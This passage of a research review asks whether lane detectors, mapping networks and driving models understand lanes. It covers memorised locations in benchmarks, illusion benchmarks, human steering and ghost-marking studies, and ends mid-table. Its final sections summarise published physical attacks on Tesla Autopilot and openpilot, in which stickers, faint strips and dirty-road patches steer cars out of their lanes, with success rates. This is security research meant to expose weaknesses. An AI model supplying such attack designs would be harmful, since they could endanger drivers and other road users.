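Sato and Chen conclude that higher scores went with worse lane-keeping, based on correlations of −0.57 to −0.65 between each detector's accuracy and its drift across the 100 scenes. Their conclusion looks mistaken. If they correlated accuracy with drift in metres, as their definitions suggest, the negative correlations mean that the car drifted less in scenes where the detector scored higher.

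Another of their experiments, which gave the detectors extra training on 100 other Comma2k19 clips, supports that reading. PolyLaneNet's accuracy rose from 78% to 93%, and its drift fell from 0.20 to 0.13 metres. For LaneATT, an anchor-based detector, accuracy rose from 89% to 93% and drift fell from 0.21 to 0.14 metres. The other two detectors barely changed on either measure. So the claim that higher-scoring detectors steer worse is unreliable, although the scores are still a poor way to rank detectors.

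The simulation is slow, so Sato and Chen also proposed a faster measure that needs only one image. The detector steers the simulated car for one step, then the car follows the true lane centre, and the measure records how far that one step pushed the car off course. Its correlation with the full measure ranged from 0.38 to 0.93, depending on the detector.

### Tests on roads the network had already seen

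Some networks draw a map instead of marking lines in an image. They turn pictures from cameras all round the car into a bird's-eye view of the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings nearby. This is called online mapping, because the network produces the map while the car drives. Most of the research uses two datasets, nuScenes (from Boston and Singapore) and Argoverse 2 (from six US cities).

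Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, found that both datasets tested networks largely on places where they had trained. In nuScenes, 85.5% of test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample, and in Argoverse 2, 41.9% did. The datasets' creators had mainly wanted to test the detection of cars and pedestrians, so they kept each drive within one set but did not separate the sets by location. That works for traffic because it moves, but roads stay in place, so a network can recognise a building or sign, reproduce the map it learned for that place, and score well without working out the lanes from the images.

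Lilja and colleagues divided the same data by place, which cut the overlap to 1.1% in nuScenes and to zero in Argoverse 2, and then retrained the networks. The field scores networks by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and here credits predicted map lines that lie within 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres of the true ones. MapTRv2, a leading network, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. When the researchers held out whole cities or districts, it averaged 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2.

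They also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many nuScenes frames from the same drives. Its score rose by as much as 24.9 points on the original split, but by at most 0.7 on the separate one. The extra frames helped the network memorize the streets it trained on but taught it almost nothing about others.

Newer models do better on roads separate from those they were trained on, but progress was slow until recently. In *MapLightning*, Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) retrained published models on Lilja and colleagues' training and test split and compared them with their own.

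| Model | nuScenes, separate places (mAP) | Argoverse 2, separate places (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| MapTR (2022) | 19.0 | 48.0 |
| MapTRv2 (2023) | 26.7 | 53.1 |
| StreamMapNet (2024) | 26.1 | 50.7 |
| MapTracker (2024) | 27.5 | 52.7 |
| AugMapNet (2026) | 27.5 | 52.1 |
| MapLightning (2026) | 35.3 | 63.3 |

Scores are far higher on the original nuScenes division, where Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report 67.3 in *MambaMap*. They also list two earlier models at 37.3 and 38.0 on a different geographic division, so even scores on separate roads are comparable only within the same division.

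*AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) helps to address the objection that the separate training set may just be worse to learn from, because it tests a single trained model on samples inside and outside the area its training covered. When mapping an area of 100 by 50 metres, the model scored 90.1 on samples inside the training area and 39.3 on those outside, though only a few hundred samples fell outside or on the border.

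Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found the same problem in end-to-end driving models. In NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for planned paths, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained each model twice, once on the original training set and once on a geographically separate one. They then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The driving score has a maximum of 100 and penalises leaving the road, hitting or nearly hitting things, and making too little progress.

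The separately trained versions lost 3.4 to 6.1 points. A model that can't recognise places, because it has no cameras or other sensors for its surroundings, lost 1.5 points, so about that much of the loss may come from other differences between the training sets. DiffusionDrive, which lost the most, lost 6.9 points at places that a drive in the original training set had passed, but only 0.7 elsewhere.

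Some of the models also drew maps, and those trained on the original set drew roads that no camera could see. DiffusionDrive's map of lane centrelines was slightly better for hidden ground than for visible ground. In one scene, the cameras showed a drivable area that the labels left out. Models trained without data from nearby marked the area, while models trained with such data omitted it, reproducing the labels instead of what the cameras showed.

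Poh and colleagues report a contrary result from Löwens, Funke and Condurache, who removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no loss for one model, DrivoR, on a benchmark whose scenes are partly computer-generated. Löwens, Funke and Condurache concluded that memorised locations were an unlikely explanation for driving scores. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with two other models, which lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Poh and colleagues did not test generated scenes, so both findings may be right.

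These results show that the networks used memorized roads as a shortcut, and that the old scores hid how much they relied on it. The networks may also have learned something more general, just as a driver who knows a junction by heart still has the concept of a lane. The relevant test is how well they perform on roads they haven't memorized.

By that measure, the models located the road fairly well in new places but were much worse at dividing it into lanes. Poh and colleagues scored DiffusionDrive's maps by how far each predicted area overlapped the true one. On visible ground, training and testing in separate places lowered the overlap for the road surface from 0.66 to 0.54. For lane centrelines, it fell from 0.32 to 0.13, a loss of about 60%. Centrelines are thin, so a small sideways error reduces their overlap more, which must account for some of the difference.

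But driving scores fell far less than map scores, and Poh and colleagues note that a model can drive well with a poor map. A path straight ahead may be safe even if the map beside it is wrong. The effect on driving was clearer on nuScenes. For SparseDrive, which uses its map when planning, the mapping score fell from 55.1 to 22.3 and the collision rate of its planned paths rose from 0.08% to 0.79%.

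A sharper test would use places where the road has changed since training, so that a system relying on memory would give the wrong answer. The dataset that Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* makes this possible. It groups scenes in which the stored map shows an older state of the road. It also keeps training and test scenes at least 50 metres apart and withholds the test maps.

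### Driving on the other side

People drive on the left in Singapore and on the right in the United States. A driver who moves from one to the other sees most of the road layout mirrored, but must still use the lanes assigned to their direction of travel. A network that has learned to "keep right" should therefore fail in Singapore, unlike one that follows the lane assignment. The test is imperfect because text on signs isn't mirrored and line colours differ between countries. It also requires a system that chooses a path, since a plain lane detector doesn't choose which side to drive on.

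In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), a driving policy (the part of a system that chooses the car's movements) trained in Singapore kept driving on the left in a simulation of Boston. One car drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. The researchers then adapted the policy to Boston without recordings of human drivers there. In the same scene, all four cars kept right and reached their goals.

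The policies in *TerraZero* (2026), which learned in simulation without examples of human driving, transferred well to unfamiliar roads. One trained only on maps of US cities scored 0.747 for realism on maps of Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and one whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. The researchers concluded that the first policy followed the local lane topology (how the lanes connect), because it should have done far worse if it had memorised "keep right".

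The Boston crash is one illustrated case, so it doesn't contradict the TerraZero figures, which are averages. Variety in training may be one reason for the difference, since the Singapore policy had trained in only one city, where keeping left always meant following the lane's direction. But keeping right always meant the same in TerraZero's US cities, so variety doesn't fully explain the difference. TerraZero also tests only whether a policy will use a lane layout supplied by a map, not whether a network could work out each lane's direction from camera images.

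There is little evidence from cameras. Lilja and colleagues held out some districts, but both of their nuScenes arrangements kept Boston and part of Singapore in the training set, so the results don't show whether detectors work on unfamiliar kinds of road. Poh and colleagues' separate training set happened to contain about 50% more Singapore scenes than the original. LTF, a camera-only model, scored 3.7 points higher when trained on this set than on the original, at Singapore locations that were in neither. More training on left-hand traffic is a plausible cause, but the advantage came from about ten drives by a single vehicle, and a direct test of this explanation was inconclusive.

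### What improves transfer

Training on more places helps. When Lilja and colleagues added the validation areas to the nuScenes training set, enlarging it by about a fifth, MapTRv2's test score on separate roads rose from 26.2 to 28.7. Using four times as many frames of the same streets had brought a smaller gain. The result is also consistent with the smaller drops in score on Argoverse 2, which covers about 17 square kilometres against 5 for nuScenes. Wider coverage seems to explain these gains, and they give no particular reason to think the network understands lanes better.

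Style transfer lets a detector train on a wider range of conditions without new labels. For *FastDraw*, Philion (2019) had labelled images of Californian highways in fair weather and unlabelled footage of Massachusetts in all kinds of weather. He used a second network to repaint the Californian images in the style of the Massachusetts ones. The lanes mostly stayed where they were, so the old labels still applied after a small correction for framing. Philion's plot of the results on 300 difficult images shows that training with 10,000 repainted examples gave a much better balance between missed and false lines.

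On TuSimple itself, the method raised accuracy slightly, from 94.9% to 95.2%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 5.9% to 7.6%. Philion suspected that repainting sometimes removed a lane and left its label on the roadside. His method assumes that lanes have much the same shapes everywhere and differ only in how they look. This training can make a detector less dependent on texture and weather, as the appearance test requires, but it can't teach a layout that the original images lack.

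Feature whitening aims at a similar result by rescaling the network's internal features and removing the correlations between them. The paper *GEONet* applied it to lane detection and claimed better generalisation, but the paper no longer counts as evidence because its authors withdrew it (AAAI Press, 2025, *Retraction Note to: GEONet*). They had left out an appendix comparing it with their earlier work, which led readers to question its originality.

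Large pretrained vision models have brought a clear gain in mapping, but on roads that had been driven before. *Leveraging Vision-Based Point Cloud Map Priors for Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes a system that stores a cloud of 3D points from earlier drives through the same place. The points alone raised the mapping score from 66.9 to 68.3 mAP. Adding features from DINOv3, a vision model trained on a very large collection of images, raised it to 75.6. The features evidently carry useful information about dividers and kerbs, but because the system needs earlier drives through a place, this result does not show that it can cope with a new one. AerialFusionMapNet, which scores 54.7 on geographically separate nuScenes roads, has a milder form of the same advantage, since it receives an aerial photograph of the area as well as the camera images.

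Teaching a driving model to draw maps may also help it on new roads. When Poh and colleagues removed the map-drawing task from training, the drop in LTF's score at unfamiliar places grew from 3.5 to 5.8 points, mainly because the separately trained version drove worse without the task. DiffusionDrive's drop hardly changed. Each version was trained only once, so the evidence that map drawing helps LTF is only suggestive.

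MapLightning's gain is the most likely to come from the network's structure, because it trained on the same roads as its rivals. Earlier networks project camera features onto a fixed grid of the ground, using the known position of each camera. Zheng and colleagues dropped the grid and the camera positions. Their network shares information between all parts of the images, then summarises the scene in a small set of internal "map tokens". Using images from a single moment, this raised the nuScenes score on separate roads from 26.7 to 30.1, and the Argoverse 2 score from 53.1 to 58.3. Adding images from three earlier moments accounts for most of the remaining rise to 35.3 and 63.3.

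Zheng and colleagues also looked at which parts of an image the network linked together. In one example, it linked a point on a lane divider to the rest of that divider and to the parallel divider across the lane. The second link suggests that the network doesn't treat each stripe separately. But a few selected images can't show that it relies on such pairs in general. Parallel lines are also only the usual outline of a lane, and old paint that no longer marks a lane can have the same outline.

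## How do misleading road marks affect lane detectors and human drivers?

Like old paint, the long thin shadows of fences, strips of tar over sealed cracks, and skid marks can all pass for lane markings. These marks suit the appearance test because they change how the road looks without moving the lanes. They mislead lane detectors, sometimes badly. Some also mislead people, although researchers have mostly studied drivers and networks on different roads and with different measures.

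### Fourteen kinds of illusion

In *LanEvil*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 94 road scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, and collected 90,292 images. They trained five detectors, one from each of the families described earlier, on 40,000 clean images and tested them on the other 50,292. Of the test images, 14,251 showed unaltered scenes and 36,041 showed versions altered with what the researchers call environmental illusions, which come in 14 types, each with five levels of severity.

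| Category | Types | Average loss of accuracy (points) | Average loss of F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Cracks, repairs, tyre marks, guard rails | 2.49 | 3.78 |
| Traffic obstruction | Pedestrians, vehicles, bicycles | 2.88 | 6.85 |
| Shadow | Shadows of streetlights, fences, rails, wires | 7.39 | 12.42 |
| Reflection | Reflections of sunlight, streetlights, vehicles | 6.81 | 12.82 |

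Over the whole test set, accuracy fell by 5.37 points and F1 by 10.70. F1 fell further because a line counts as found only if more than 85% of its points are correct, so a shadow across one stretch can make the whole line count as missed. The mildest illusions lowered accuracy by 2.61 points and F1 by 7.06, while the most severe lowered them by 19.12 and 34.10.

Some of the 14 types hide lane markings instead of imitating them, and would lower the score of even a network with a perfect concept of a lane. Cracks, repairs, tyre marks and shadows are better tests of the concept, and their effects differ widely. Brightness may partly explain why, since cracks and tyre marks are dark, while sunlight through the gaps in a rail can cast bright stripes similar to paint in colour and shape. But shadows also darken the real lines, and the averages don't distinguish false lines from missed ones.

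In 2026 Zhang and colleagues published an enlarged version of the benchmark, LanEvil++, and added two stronger anchor-based detectors, LaneFormer and CLRNet.

| Detector | Family | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, illusions | F1, clean | F1, illusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | Segmentation | 69.36 | 65.31 | 49.19 | 37.71 |
| GANet | Keypoint | 88.08 | 80.55 | 83.25 | 68.64 |
| LaneATT | Anchor-based | 78.85 | 73.53 | 53.80 | 42.95 |
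| UFLD | Row-wise | 69.90 | 65.45 | 31.65 | 23.57 |
| BezierLaneNet | Curve-fitting | 75.52 | 70.00 | 47.95 | 39.49 |
| LaneFormer | Anchor-based | 89.98 | 84.69 | 86.11 | 75.68 |
| CLRNet | Anchor-based | 88.21 | 83.49 | 83.40 | 73.89 |

GANet lost the most points of accuracy and SCNN the fewest, but SCNN started from a lower score. As a share of its clean F1 score, SCNN lost 23%, compared with 18% for GANet and 11% to 12% for CLRNet and LaneFormer. UFLD lost the largest share, at 26%. On this measure, the better detectors were generally more robust, though all of them got worse. Combining two kinds of illusion in the same scene raised GANet's average loss of accuracy only from 7.5 to 8.9 points.

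Simulated images are an imperfect substitute for photographs. A LaneATT network trained on the real TuSimple images scored an F1 of 96.77 on TuSimple but 48.34 on LanEvil's test images, and extra training on LanEvil's clean images raised the LanEvil score only to 62.92. The researchers consider the gap between simulated and real images fairly small. That view is better supported by the reverse test, in which a LaneATT network trained only on the simulated images scored 91.56 on TuSimple.

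To check the result on real roads, the researchers repeatedly drove the same highways and city routes in different weather and at different times of day, then picked out 1,400 frames containing the 14 types of illusion. Compared with normal frames of matching scenes, LaneATT's accuracy fell by 7.48 points with road damage, 8.61 with obstruction, 13.55 with shadows and 12.84 with reflections. These losses are larger than the simulated ones, so the problem is not an artefact of the simulator. But because the researchers chose the frames for their illusions, the figures don't show how often a driver would meet such a scene.

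### From a false line to a wrong turn

The 2024 team connected openpilot to the simulator to test whether the illusions also affect steering. They ran eight scenes, two from each category, five times each, starting the car 5 to 10 metres before the illusion. They counted an error if the car moved more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds. With road damage, openpilot made this error in 92.31% of frames, and in a scene with tyre marks the car hit a wall. Road damage had reduced the five detectors' accuracy on still images less than any other category, which is another reason not to infer steering from benchmark scores. The simulated scenery may have caused some of the swerving, because it differs from the real roads openpilot was built for.

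Apollo, self-driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, stops when a lane line crosses its path, so the researchers counted stops instead. It stopped in six of the eight scenes. Stopping for a shadow is probably safer than steering into a wall, but it could cause a collision on a motorway.

The clearest steering result is for LMDrive, the language-based driving model, because Zhang and colleagues also reported its results without illusions. LMDrive met the same criterion for a sideways error in 77.5% of cases with illusions and 11.25% without, so the illusions caused most of the errors.

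Four other language-based models seemed much more robust when they only had to answer questions. Another language model graded their answers against reference answers, and the grades fell by just 2.03 points on average. Shadows, the worst category for ordinary detectors' accuracy, lowered the grades by only 0.56 points. Perhaps language-based models are better at recognising a shadow as a shadow. But LMDrive's swerving is a reason for doubt, and so is the fact that only one of the six question types covered lane structure and markings, since a model can describe the weather or name the vehicles ahead without knowing where the lines are.

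The researchers also tested the two approaches in small robot vehicles on a tabletop track, where overhead lamps cast the shadows and textured patches imitated road damage. A vehicle using LaneATT completed 32 of 40 runs on the plain track and 9 of 40 with illusions. One using language-based models completed 23 of 40 on the plain track and 4 of 40 with illusions. The first vehicle's controller chose left, right or straight ahead every half second, based on the position of the detected lane centre. A full-size car would smooth out some of those errors, so its completion rate probably wouldn't drop by the same amount.

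Training can make detectors less vulnerable to misleading marks. The method in the 2024 study starts with images on which the detector did worse than average, and computes which regions most influenced its output. It cuts out the influential regions that overlap little with any labelled line and blends them into other training images. The detector then trains on images containing misleading patterns that are not labelled as lanes. This raised the accuracy of LaneATT and UFLD by 3.76 points on average, while other methods raised it by 1.24. Adversarial training, which uses images with small deliberate alterations, lowered accuracy by 1.45 points.

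The 2026 version also blends in regions that the detector had neglected, and gains 4.23 points. It helped LaneATT somewhat with snow and blur too, so the network seems to have learned more than which marks to ignore. But the network could have learned to distinguish paint from other stripes more reliably without learning anything about who may drive where, in which case it would still follow old paint.

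### How people keep to a lane

Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that these illusions are natural to human perception, but they did not test whether people can find the lanes. They showed 100 people 300 images, half simulated and half real, for three seconds each, and asked how natural each one looked. The simulated images averaged 3.89 out of 5 and the real ones 3.98. These ratings support the quality of the simulation but do not show how people would drive through the scenes. The 2026 paper gives a reason to doubt that they would always cope, since crash databases in the United States and Britain list shadows, dazzling reflections and blocked views among the causes of accidents. However, a shadow may contribute to a crash by hiding a pedestrian rather than by looking like a line.

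In *Where we look when we steer*, Land and Lee (1994) recorded drivers' gaze and steering-wheel angle on a winding road. One to two seconds before reaching a bend, drivers looked for its tangent point, and they kept looking back at it on the way round. The tangent point is the innermost point of the bend as the driver sees it. Its direction relative to the car's heading predicts how sharply the road will curve.

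Salvucci and Gray (2004), in *A two-point visual control model of steering*, proposed that drivers use a near point to stay in the middle of the lane and a far point to prepare for the road ahead. The model uses only the direction from the driver to each point. In simulation, it reproduced how people change lanes, correct a sideways drift and take bends with part of the view hidden. Neumann and Deml (2011), in *The Two-Point Visual Control Model of Steering*, put the near region about 8 metres in front of the car and the far region 0.9 seconds ahead, or 18 metres at 20 metres per second.

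In an earlier experiment, Land and Horwood hid parts of the road from drivers. People steered smoothly without the near part but strayed from their position in the lane. They held their position much better when the far part was hidden instead, but steered less smoothly. Later work suggested that the display's refresh rate might explain some of this difference.

Researchers still dispute exactly where drivers look. *Driver Gaze Behavior Is Different in Normal Curve Driving* reports that people can steer with their eyes fixed on the tangent point when told to, but don't normally do so. Their eye movements are more consistent with following points on the path they are about to take. According to *Systematic Observation of an Expert Driver's Gaze Strategy*, an experienced driver looks almost exclusively at the far road and can monitor the near road with peripheral vision.

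The far point does not have to be a painted mark. *Drivers' Visual Behavior-Guided RRT Motion Planner for Autonomous On-Road Driving* lists the vanishing point and a car in front as alternatives to the tangent point. Drivers can judge the near point from a kerb, a grass verge or a line. Because people have several independent cues, one false line does not necessarily determine where they steer. Expectation presumably helps too, since a driver who has been in a lane for a kilometre has reason to distrust a stripe that suddenly cuts across it. These studies did not measure its effect separately.

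The two-point model explains how people stay in the middle of a strip of road once they have chosen it. In this respect it resembles the controller in a lane-centring system. A concept of a lane would matter earlier, when the driver or the network decides which strip to follow. Most steering research assumes that this choice has already been made.

There is less evidence about roads with no visible markings. On an unpainted residential street, kerbs, parked cars and oncoming traffic usually show drivers where to go. A wide motorway interchange offers fewer cues, so drivers who understand what a lane is may still not know where the lanes are. In *Orange Work Zone Pavement Markings*, DeDene and Dupont describe the rebuilding of the Zoo Interchange near Milwaukee, where snow and salt residue hid the lane lines in the winter of 2013–14. They call driving through it "perilous", especially where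 the lanes shifted.

Williamson and Lin (2023) noted in *Effectiveness of Contrast Markings on Roadways and Orange Markings in Work Zones* that lane-keeping cameras could not detect markings in snow or fog, and that some cars used radar to follow the vehicle ahead when the lines disappeared. Human drivers can do much the same, and both risk following the lead vehicle into the wrong place.

### Ghost markings

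The best evidence that false lines mislead people comes from roadworks. When crews move a lane, they grind or blast away the old lines, but often leave scars or bits of paint that highway engineers call ghost markings. Shaw, Chitturi and Noyce write in *Special-Color Pavement Marking for Highway Work Zones* that these can stand out in some kinds of light. A Minnesota driver told the Star Tribune that in rain, early-morning darkness and glare it was "almost impossible to determine the correct lane markings".

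For *Removing Residual Lane Markings to Reduce Driver Confusion* (2024), Hurwitz, Jashami and colleagues filmed five sites in Oregon where crews had removed markings. Of 18,270 vehicles, 1,664 (9.1%) departed from their lane. That figure overstates the problem, because the researchers counted a departure even if only a wing mirror was over the middle of a line. In about 30% of the departures, a tyre went beyond the line's outer edge.

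The ghost markings may not have caused most of these departures either. The rate ranged from 3.2% to 15.3%, and the two highest rates came from sites where drivers had a reason and the room to move over. In Springfield they were passing parked cars, and in Ashland a roadworks sign stood in the cycle lane beside an empty turning lane. The site with the lowest rate had clear shoulders and oncoming traffic. Observers in Ashland noted 26 vehicles that kept to one side of the turning lane, apparently to avoid the old marking, and three that entered the lane and swerved back, possibly in confusion. Those three were among 5,042 vehicles, although observers could not have recognised every confused driver from a roadside video.

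Uncertainty was far more common among people who watched the roads on a screen. Hurwitz and colleagues showed dashboard video from three of the sites to 40 licensed drivers, each of whom saw nine of twelve scenes. Depending on the scene, between none and a third of viewers said they had been confused about where to be on the road. The scene that confused the largest share was filmed in dry daylight. In another, filmed on a wet day, 73% noticed something unusual about the markings and 30% were confused, but only 3% rated their confidence about the correct lane as poor.

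These viewers were not driving, and they learned from the repeated questions to look for problems. Their answers still suggest that people often notice when lines conflict and resolve the conflict. The viewers overwhelmingly said that darkness and rain made the correct lines harder to follow, and both conditions can also hide markings from a camera.

The evidence on crashes is weak. *Effectiveness Study of Methods for Removing Temporary Pavement Markings* (2013) warns that badly removed markings can lead to fatal accidents, but that warning doesn't establish how often this happens. One possible remedy is to paint temporary lines orange so that drivers can tell them from the old white ones. Williamson and Lin estimated that orange lines reduced lane-departure crashes by 74% at two sites in Indiana, though they caution that the sections were short and the crashes few. The orange lines may also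 have worked by making drivers slow down, since average speed at one site was 4 miles per hour lower on the side with orange lines.

Williamson and Lin also tested the lane-departure and lane-keeping systems of ordinary cars at 55 to 70 miles per hour, trying each type of marking at least 50 times. The systems detected white, yellow and orange lines every time, although worn dashes delayed some warnings until the car was 6 to 12 inches over the line. The systems never responded to a ghost marking, even where some paint remained in the groove.

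This looks better than the performance of the Oregon viewers, but most of the Indiana ghost markings lay in the middle of a lane or crossed it diagonally. A system that looks for lines along the sides of the car would ignore such marks even without information about which line was in force. Ghost markings that run close beside the new lines would be a harder test, and Williamson and Lin acknowledge that the result might then differ.

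### Do people and networks fail on the same images?

Average scores can't show whether two observers make the same mistakes. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced a measure called error consistency, which compares their answers image by image and removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

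Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of images each observer gets right. $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share on which they are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what that share would be if their errors were unrelated. A value of 1 means they fail on the same images, and 0 means their errors overlap no more than they would by chance.

Suppose a driver and a detector each find the lane in 80 of 100 misleading images. If their errors were unrelated, they would both fail on about four images, and their expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, would be 0.68. If they both failed on six, they would agree on 72 images, and κ would be (0.72 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.125. If they both failed on ten, κ would be 0.375.

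Those two values are close to ones measured with pictures of objects. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) compared children, adults and networks on distorted pictures. Consistency averaged 0.361 between people of different age groups and 0.127 between people and networks. The networks' errors therefore overlapped with people's more than chance would predict, but much less than people's errors overlapped with each other's. As the noise increased, people also agreed more about which pictures were hard.

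Newer networks are more accurate but have not closed that gap. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that models now outperform people on some kinds of distortion. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted 65 distortion conditions by how hard people found them. Models that combine vision and language made the most consistently human-like errors, but no model came close to the agreement between people. On moderately distorted pictures, though, several models chose wrong answers that resembled people's nearly as much as people's resembled each other's. People largely stopped agreeing with each other when they could only guess, so a fair test on lanes should leave out images in which nobody can see the road.

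*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested whether vision models group and recognise shapes as people do, and found that more accurate models did not necessarily agree more with people on silhouettes. Grouping matters for lanes because both drivers and detectors have to join separate dashes into one line. But none of these experiments used roads, and a network trained on lanes may fail differently from one trained to name objects. The experiments make it likely that detectors make some errors that people don't, but they don't show which ones.

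We have to judge which errors people share with detectors from road studies, which rarely test both on the same scene. Both probably struggle when snow, glare or wet roads at night hide the lines, since both depend on seeing them. Ghost markings that run alongside the current lines may be another shared problem. They mislead some people, and a detector that relies on long parallel stripes has little information in a single image to identify the current pair.

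Errors caused by tyre marks and bars of sunlight in an otherwise clear view seem more specific to lane detectors. People can usually see that a stripe of light comes from the rail beside it, and they can check it against the road edge and other traffic. Researchers could test this inference directly by showing drivers LanEvil's paired images, asking them to mark the lane, and computing κ between the drivers and each detector.

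People and detectors also respond differently to doubtful lines. Many of the Oregon viewers noticed a problem with the markings, and a driver who notices can slow down or follow the car in front. A standard detector has no output to report that two sets of lines conflict. Unless another part of the car checks for the conflict, the controller will steer by whichever lines the detector returns.

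## What do deliberate attacks on lane detection show?

Shadows and old paint can mislead a lane detector by accident, but an attacker can choose marks that mislead it. Security researchers have used marks that most drivers would ignore to lead cars out of their lanes, mostly in simulation but sometimes with real cars. These attacks show that detectors rely partly on features that have nothing to do with who may use a lane, but they are much weaker evidence that a network has no concept of a lane.

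### Stickers at a crossroads

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), from the Keen Security Lab of the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes two ways of attacking the lane detection of a Tesla Model S. The researchers first tried to make a real line disappear. Slight changes to the line in the camera image hardly affected the detector. Patches stuck around a line on a real road did remove it from the car's display, but the researchers thought any driver would notice the patches. They concluded that the detector was robust, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly hidden lines.

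They then tried to create a false line. When they added three tiny squares to a camera image, the detector detected a line with high confidence. On the road, they put a few small stickers in an intersection that had no lines. The car identified the stickers as a continuation of the line on its right and steered itself toward the oncoming side of the road.

Tencent Keen Security Lab thought the two results were connected. A detector that has learned to report a worn line from a few scraps of paint may also report a line from a few stickers in a row. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, for example by comparing networks trained with and without worn lines. Designers may be able to avoid the trade-off, since scraps of a real line usually lead to better-preserved paint, and a detector could check for that.

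Many people would also see three square stickers in a row as a dotted line, and road crews paint dotted guide lines across junctions. The car's stranger mistake was following the line, because a driver who took the stickers for a guide line would still see that it led to the wrong side of the road. The researchers made the same point, and found that the car's steering decisions relied only on the lines its cameras detected.

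Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern given that a driver can easily override Autopilot". In that reply, Tesla addressed safety but did not dispute that the detector mistook stickers for a line.

*Too Good to Be Safe* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2021), a peer-reviewed sequel using the same 2018 software, searched automatically for marks that were faint to people but produced a strong line in the detector's output. In all five scenes tested, the detector had reported no line on the side in question, and adding a single strip 1 to 5 cm wide made it report one. Strips that ran along the road worked better than strips turned 25 or 30 degrees away from it. The detector was therefore selective about a line's direction but accepted strips far narrower than normal paint.

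On a real road, the car followed such marks across a crossroads at about 40 km/h and ended up 5.1 metres to the side, in the oncoming lane. Jing and colleagues estimated that the swerve took 0.918 seconds, too little time for a driver to react. That estimate is doubtful, because the car would have had to travel at about 30 degrees to the road throughout. Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour and repeated that drivers must pay full attention, but did not mention any plan to fix the weakness.

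### Dirt that bends the lines

A false line is ambiguous evidence, because a person might also mistake it for a real one. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by preserving the real lines. Their attack uses a patch that looks like a road repair with a pattern of grey smudges. They redrew any lane lines that the patch would cover and kept every smudge darker than the lines, so a driver would see a dirty stretch of road in an unchanged lane.

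The researchers attacked the lane-centring system in a December 2019 version of openpilot. They used 40 ten-second clips of Californian driving, half of them on highways, and tried to push the car left and right separately in each, for a total of 80 scenarios. Software added the patch to the images and calculated how the car would move and what its camera would record next. An attack succeeded if the car moved 0.735 metres sideways on a highway, or 0.285 metres on a local road, within 2.5 seconds. Those distances bring a typical car to the edge of its lane, and 2.5 seconds is a common estimate of how long drivers take to react to a hazard.

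The faintest of three patterns succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios and the other two in all of them. The successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average. Each pattern had to mislead the detector on many images in a row, because the steering can turn only slightly between images. At 45 miles per hour, misleading it on a single image would move the car by at most 0.3 millimetres.

Sato and colleagues also tested false lines in the same area of road. They tried many positions for a solid white line and kept the most effective one.

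| Length of road altered | Smudges, success rate | False white line, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 metres | 66.25% | 2.5% |
| 18 metres | 82.5% | 13.75% |
| 24 metres | 90.75% | 31.25% |
| 36 metres | 100% | 53.75% |

With the real lines in view, the detector was fairly good at resisting a short false line, but the patch's smudges, which don't look like a line, misled it far more often. This makes the patch stronger evidence about concepts than the Tesla stickers, since a person who drifted left because of the smudges could not point to any line as the reason. The detector failed the appearance test in almost every scenario, because its answer changed even though the lane, its markings and its edges stayed the same.

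In a survey of 100 people, fewer than 25% said they would take over driving before the patch took effect, even with the most visible pattern. The survey did not ask people to find the lane, but they probably could have, since both lines were in plain view.

The physical evidence is less complete. On a one-twelfth-scale paper road, the printed patch made openpilot request a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, compared with 0.9 degrees to the right without it. In a separate test with a Toyota Camry running openpilot, the researchers fed the effect of the attack directly into the software instead of laying a patch on the road. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten attempts, and its automatic emergency braking never engaged. This test shows what happens once a detector is wrong, but not whether a real patch would fool it at speed.

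### Four kinds of detector under attack

The patch was designed with full knowledge of openpilot, so its success might have reflected a peculiarity of that system. In *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, Sato and Chen (2021) attacked four detectors trained on TuSimple, each from a different family. They did not include a keypoint detector. They measured accuracy in 60 scenarios made from TuSimple images, then let openpilot's controller steer by each detector's lines in 40 highway scenarios from Comma2k19.

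| Detector | Family | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, smudges | Accuracy, false line | Driven out of lane, smudges | Driven out of lane, false line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | Anchor-based | 94% | 51% | 78% | 78% | 90% |
| SCNN | Segmentation | 89% | 58% | 72% | 78% | 58% |
| UFLD | Row-wise | 87% | 36% | 58% | 75% | 83% |
| PolyLaneNet | Curve-fitting | 72% | 53% | 68% | 48% | 30% |

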